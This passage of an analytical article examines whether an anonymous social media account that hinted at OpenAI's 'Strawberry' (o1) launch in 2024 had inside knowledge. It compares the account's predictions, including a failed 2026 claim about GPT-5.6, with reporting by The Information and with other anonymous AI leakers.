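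A wrong claim doesn't rule out inside knowledge, because an insider can pass on a date that the company later changes. OpenAI reportedly brought Strawberry's release forward (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI’s most advanced AI model Strawberry to launch earlier than planned*, 2024). A change like that could explain an error of days or weeks, but GPT-5 arrived almost a year after the date the account gave. It also can't explain why the account credited OpenAI with a model that xAI had made.

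### What the account got right

The account was talking about Strawberry more than a month before the launch, so it meets the timing condition. It fails the other two because "altman's strawberry is the key" gives no date, product name or description of what the model would do, and the code name had been in the press since July.

One detail suggests the account may have been working from press reports. Haynes wrote that it posted about Strawberry, which she described as able to plan and to navigate the internet on its own. That description matches Reuters' July report, but o1-preview could not browse the web. It is unclear from her sentence whether the description was hers or the account's. If it was the account's, the account had repeated a public report, including a part that did not apply to the released product.

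The other correct claims are no better evidence of inside knowledge. "Level two" had also been in the press since July, and the account contradicted itself about whether GPT-5 would come next.

An outsider made a comparable forecast at the time. Paul Roetzer, who runs Marketing AI Institute, a training and media company, said on his podcast in August that he thought OpenAI had finished building its next model and was "just finalizing timing and plans" for the release, as Marketing AI Institute reported. This was a good guess, since outside safety testers already had versions of o1. Roetzer presented it as speculation. He had seen the strawberry account's posts, so his forecast was not fully independent of them, but he was also drawing on Altman's photograph and the news about OpenAI's staff. (He also guessed that the account was "some form of AI" with some human involvement, for which no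 evidence has emerged.)

### The case for an insider

Believers could point to several signs of inside knowledge. Altman had replied to the account, and he and ChatGPT's official account reportedly followed it. A new version of GPT-4o appeared the same week the account was talking about one, and OpenAI launched Strawberry about five weeks after the "level two" post. Haynes also noticed that the account often posted about universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work, which Altman has publicly supported. An ordinary troll might manage one or two of these but would be less likely to manage all of them.

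But someone who followed OpenAI closely and ran a popular joke account could. Altman's reply and the reported follows would show that he had noticed the account, but not that he knew who ran it or had told them anything. A friendly public reply from the chief executive would have been a strange response to an employee leaking secrets.

The reply makes more sense if OpenAI had approved the account as a publicity stunt, as some people suspected. But it is hard to see why the company would then have let the account promise GPT-5 for 15 August, since it had no such product to release and the stunt would have disappointed the people it was meant to excite.

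The new GPT-4o is weak evidence of inside knowledge because no surviving post shows the account naming it before OpenAI did. The timing of the Strawberry launch is not much better evidence. The account had led its followers to expect a launch on particular days in August, so a September launch fits only the general idea that something was coming. The account could have taken its claims about universal basic income from opinions that Altman has expressed in public.

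### "Totally untrue"

On 27 August Business Insider wrote that the account had played up the idea that an insider might be running it, "which was eventually revealed to be totally untrue". The word "revealed" suggests that somebody had exposed the owner or the owner had confessed. The article describes neither and refers readers to Herrman's column in New York magazine.

In the Intelligencer column, Herrman mentions only that the predicted release dates were wrong and that the community turned against the account. He does not describe an exposure either. Failed predictions are a good reason to distrust an account, but they can't prove that its owner had no connection to OpenAI, because an employee in an unrelated job could have been just as wrong.

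According to Haynes, the account claimed to be an Uber driver from Texas. This is the closest thing to a denial in the coverage, and it is hard to reconcile with the account's hints about inside access. But the claim is unverified, the account joked constantly, and Haynes did not take the claim at face value. Business Insider would have been more accurate in calling the suggestion of insider status unsupported.

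### What reporters with sources knew

The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology business, published two important reports before the launch. In the first, in late August, it reported that researchers aimed to release Strawberry as part of a chatbot, possibly ChatGPT, "as soon as this fall", citing two people who had been involved in the effort. They said the model could solve maths problems it had not seen before and that OpenAI had also trained it on programming problems.

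The report included other details. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly preparing to launch new ‘Strawberry’ AI model* (2024) mentioned that the model had solved Connections, a New York Times word puzzle. DailyAI relayed that OpenAI was working on two versions, a smaller one for chat products and a larger one to generate training data for a future model called Orion. OpenAI had also shown Strawberry to US national security officials, and The Information headlined its 27 August newsletter with that demonstration.

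The second report, on 10 September, said that OpenAI would release Strawberry within two weeks. *OpenAI plans to release 'Strawberry' for ChatGPT in two weeks, Information reports* (2024), a Reuters summary in The Star, described the report's sources as two people who had tested the model. The table compares the report, mostly as SiliconANGLE summarised it, with what OpenAI released.

| Detail | The Information's report, 10 September | The launch, 12 September |
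|---|---|---|
| Timing | Within two weeks | Two days after the report |
| Place in ChatGPT | Separate from the existing models, perhaps as a choice in a list | Separate models that users could select |
| Input | Text only | No image or file uploads |
| Time to answer | Usually 10 to 20 seconds | 30 seconds for a puzzle in one demonstration |
| First users | Probably existing subscribers | Plus and Team subscribers |
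| Message limits | Hourly | Weekly |

The period for the message limits was wrong, and the response time was only approximate. The report also mentioned a possible more expensive plan with faster answers, whereas the Pro plan in December offered more computing power for hard problems. The rest was accurate. Metz (2024), covering the launch for Bloomberg, confirmed the Strawberry name and the lack of image and file uploads.

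According to the report, some testers also complained that the model took too long over simple questions and that its better answers might not justify the wait. It was supposed to remember earlier conversations but sometimes struggled to. These are the kind of mundane shortcomings that a person learns about by using a product.

None of the account's surviving posts contains similar details, such as how long the model takes to answer, what kinds of input it accepts or where it would appear in ChatGPT. The comparison is a little unfair because the record of the posts is patchy. But followers who wanted to prove the account right would have had good reason to circulate an accurate description of o1 after the launch.

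### The weeks around the launch

It is not clear what the account posted between mid-August and 12 September, or whether it claimed vindication afterwards. The articles that preserved its earlier posts date mostly from August, and those from later that month quote the same few lines. Herrman's column appeared in a print issue dated 9–22 September, a period that includes the launch, but it quotes only posts from early August.

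This gap matters because posts from these weeks could have been the best evidence in the account's favour. A prediction on 1 September that Strawberry would launch on the 12th would have been strong evidence. So would a pre-launch mention of the name "o1", which does not appear in SiliconANGLE's summary of the 10 September report. A post after that report saying the launch was days away would have been weak evidence, because The Information's readers already knew. A claim of vindication after the launch would add nothing unless it pointed to an earlier post that met the three conditions.

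### "Crush fable on thursday"

The account was still making predictions almost two years later. On 10 June 2026 it said a cheap, ungated model would "crush fable on thursday". Fable was Claude Fable 5, which OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had released the day before. "Ungated" presumably meant that people could use the new model without special approval, but it could also refer to Fable 5's safeguards, which blocked some requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology.

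The quoted words do not name the new model's maker, but OpenAI is the obvious candidate given the account's history. On Thursday, 11 June, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to buy Ona, a company whose technology would let its coding agent, Codex, keep working in the cloud. It also announced small updates to Codex, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is making Codex more useful in Chrome and the cloud* (2026). Mini-Step's personal blog post *OpenAI Expands Codex and ChatGPT Enterprise (6.11)* (2026) adds that the bank BBVA was extending ChatGPT to 100,000 employees. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no new ChatGPT model between 28 May and 9 July.

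OpenAI did have a model on the way. According to DigitalToday, a South Korean technology site, The Information reported on the same day as the account's post that OpenAI would release a model code-named "5.6" in June. The report drew on a person familiar with the timeline and on a message to staff from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By the end of that day, anyone who had read the report could easily have predicted that OpenAI would release something soon. The account also named the day, said the model would not be gated and claimed it would crush Fable.

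All three additions were wrong for GPT-5.6. OpenAI announced the model on 26 June as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. The US government had requested this restriction, according to the announcement quoted in Willison (2026). The model opened to the public on Thursday 9 July, four weeks after the predicted Thursday. Reviewers were divided on how it compared with Fable 5. In Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent*, the investor Matt Shumer called it an amazing model but said Fable was "quite a bit better" on almost every task he had tried.

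The account was more accurate about price. The GPT-5.6 series included two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as its previous model, GPT-5.5, at half the cost. But if the account meant OpenAI, its prediction still failed. The Information's report was more accurate, since OpenAI began releasing the model in June, though only to selected partners. One failed prediction in 2026 is weak evidence about what the account knew in 2024, but it does not suggest that the account had since acquired a good source.

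### Anonymous accounts with better records

Some people who followed OpenAI closely trusted a different anonymous account in 2024, so anonymity was not the problem. On 10 September, Romero (2024) described Jimmy Apples as "OpenAI's number one leaker" in *OpenAI to Launch AI Model That Can Reason in 2 Weeks* and treated that account's return to posting as a sign that a release was near. However, he was writing about a report by The Information, a better source, so his readers learned little more from the account's return.

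By August 2026, anonymous leaks had become a routine part of AI news. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* called an account named "leo" a "reliable AI leaker", though it did not count the account's hits and misses and warned that the rumour mill was sometimes wrong. It also described how a post from leo can pass to a larger account and then to investors and chief executives, who add their own guesses. Someone who sees the rumour in four places may think four sources have confirmed it, when all four are repeating one post.

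Some of the accounts Axios named do not need a source inside a company. Tibor Blaho, for example, finds unreleased features by reverse engineering software, which means taking it apart to work out how it functions. Someone who does this can make a specific, correct prediction that nobody has published before, using only software the company has already released to the public.
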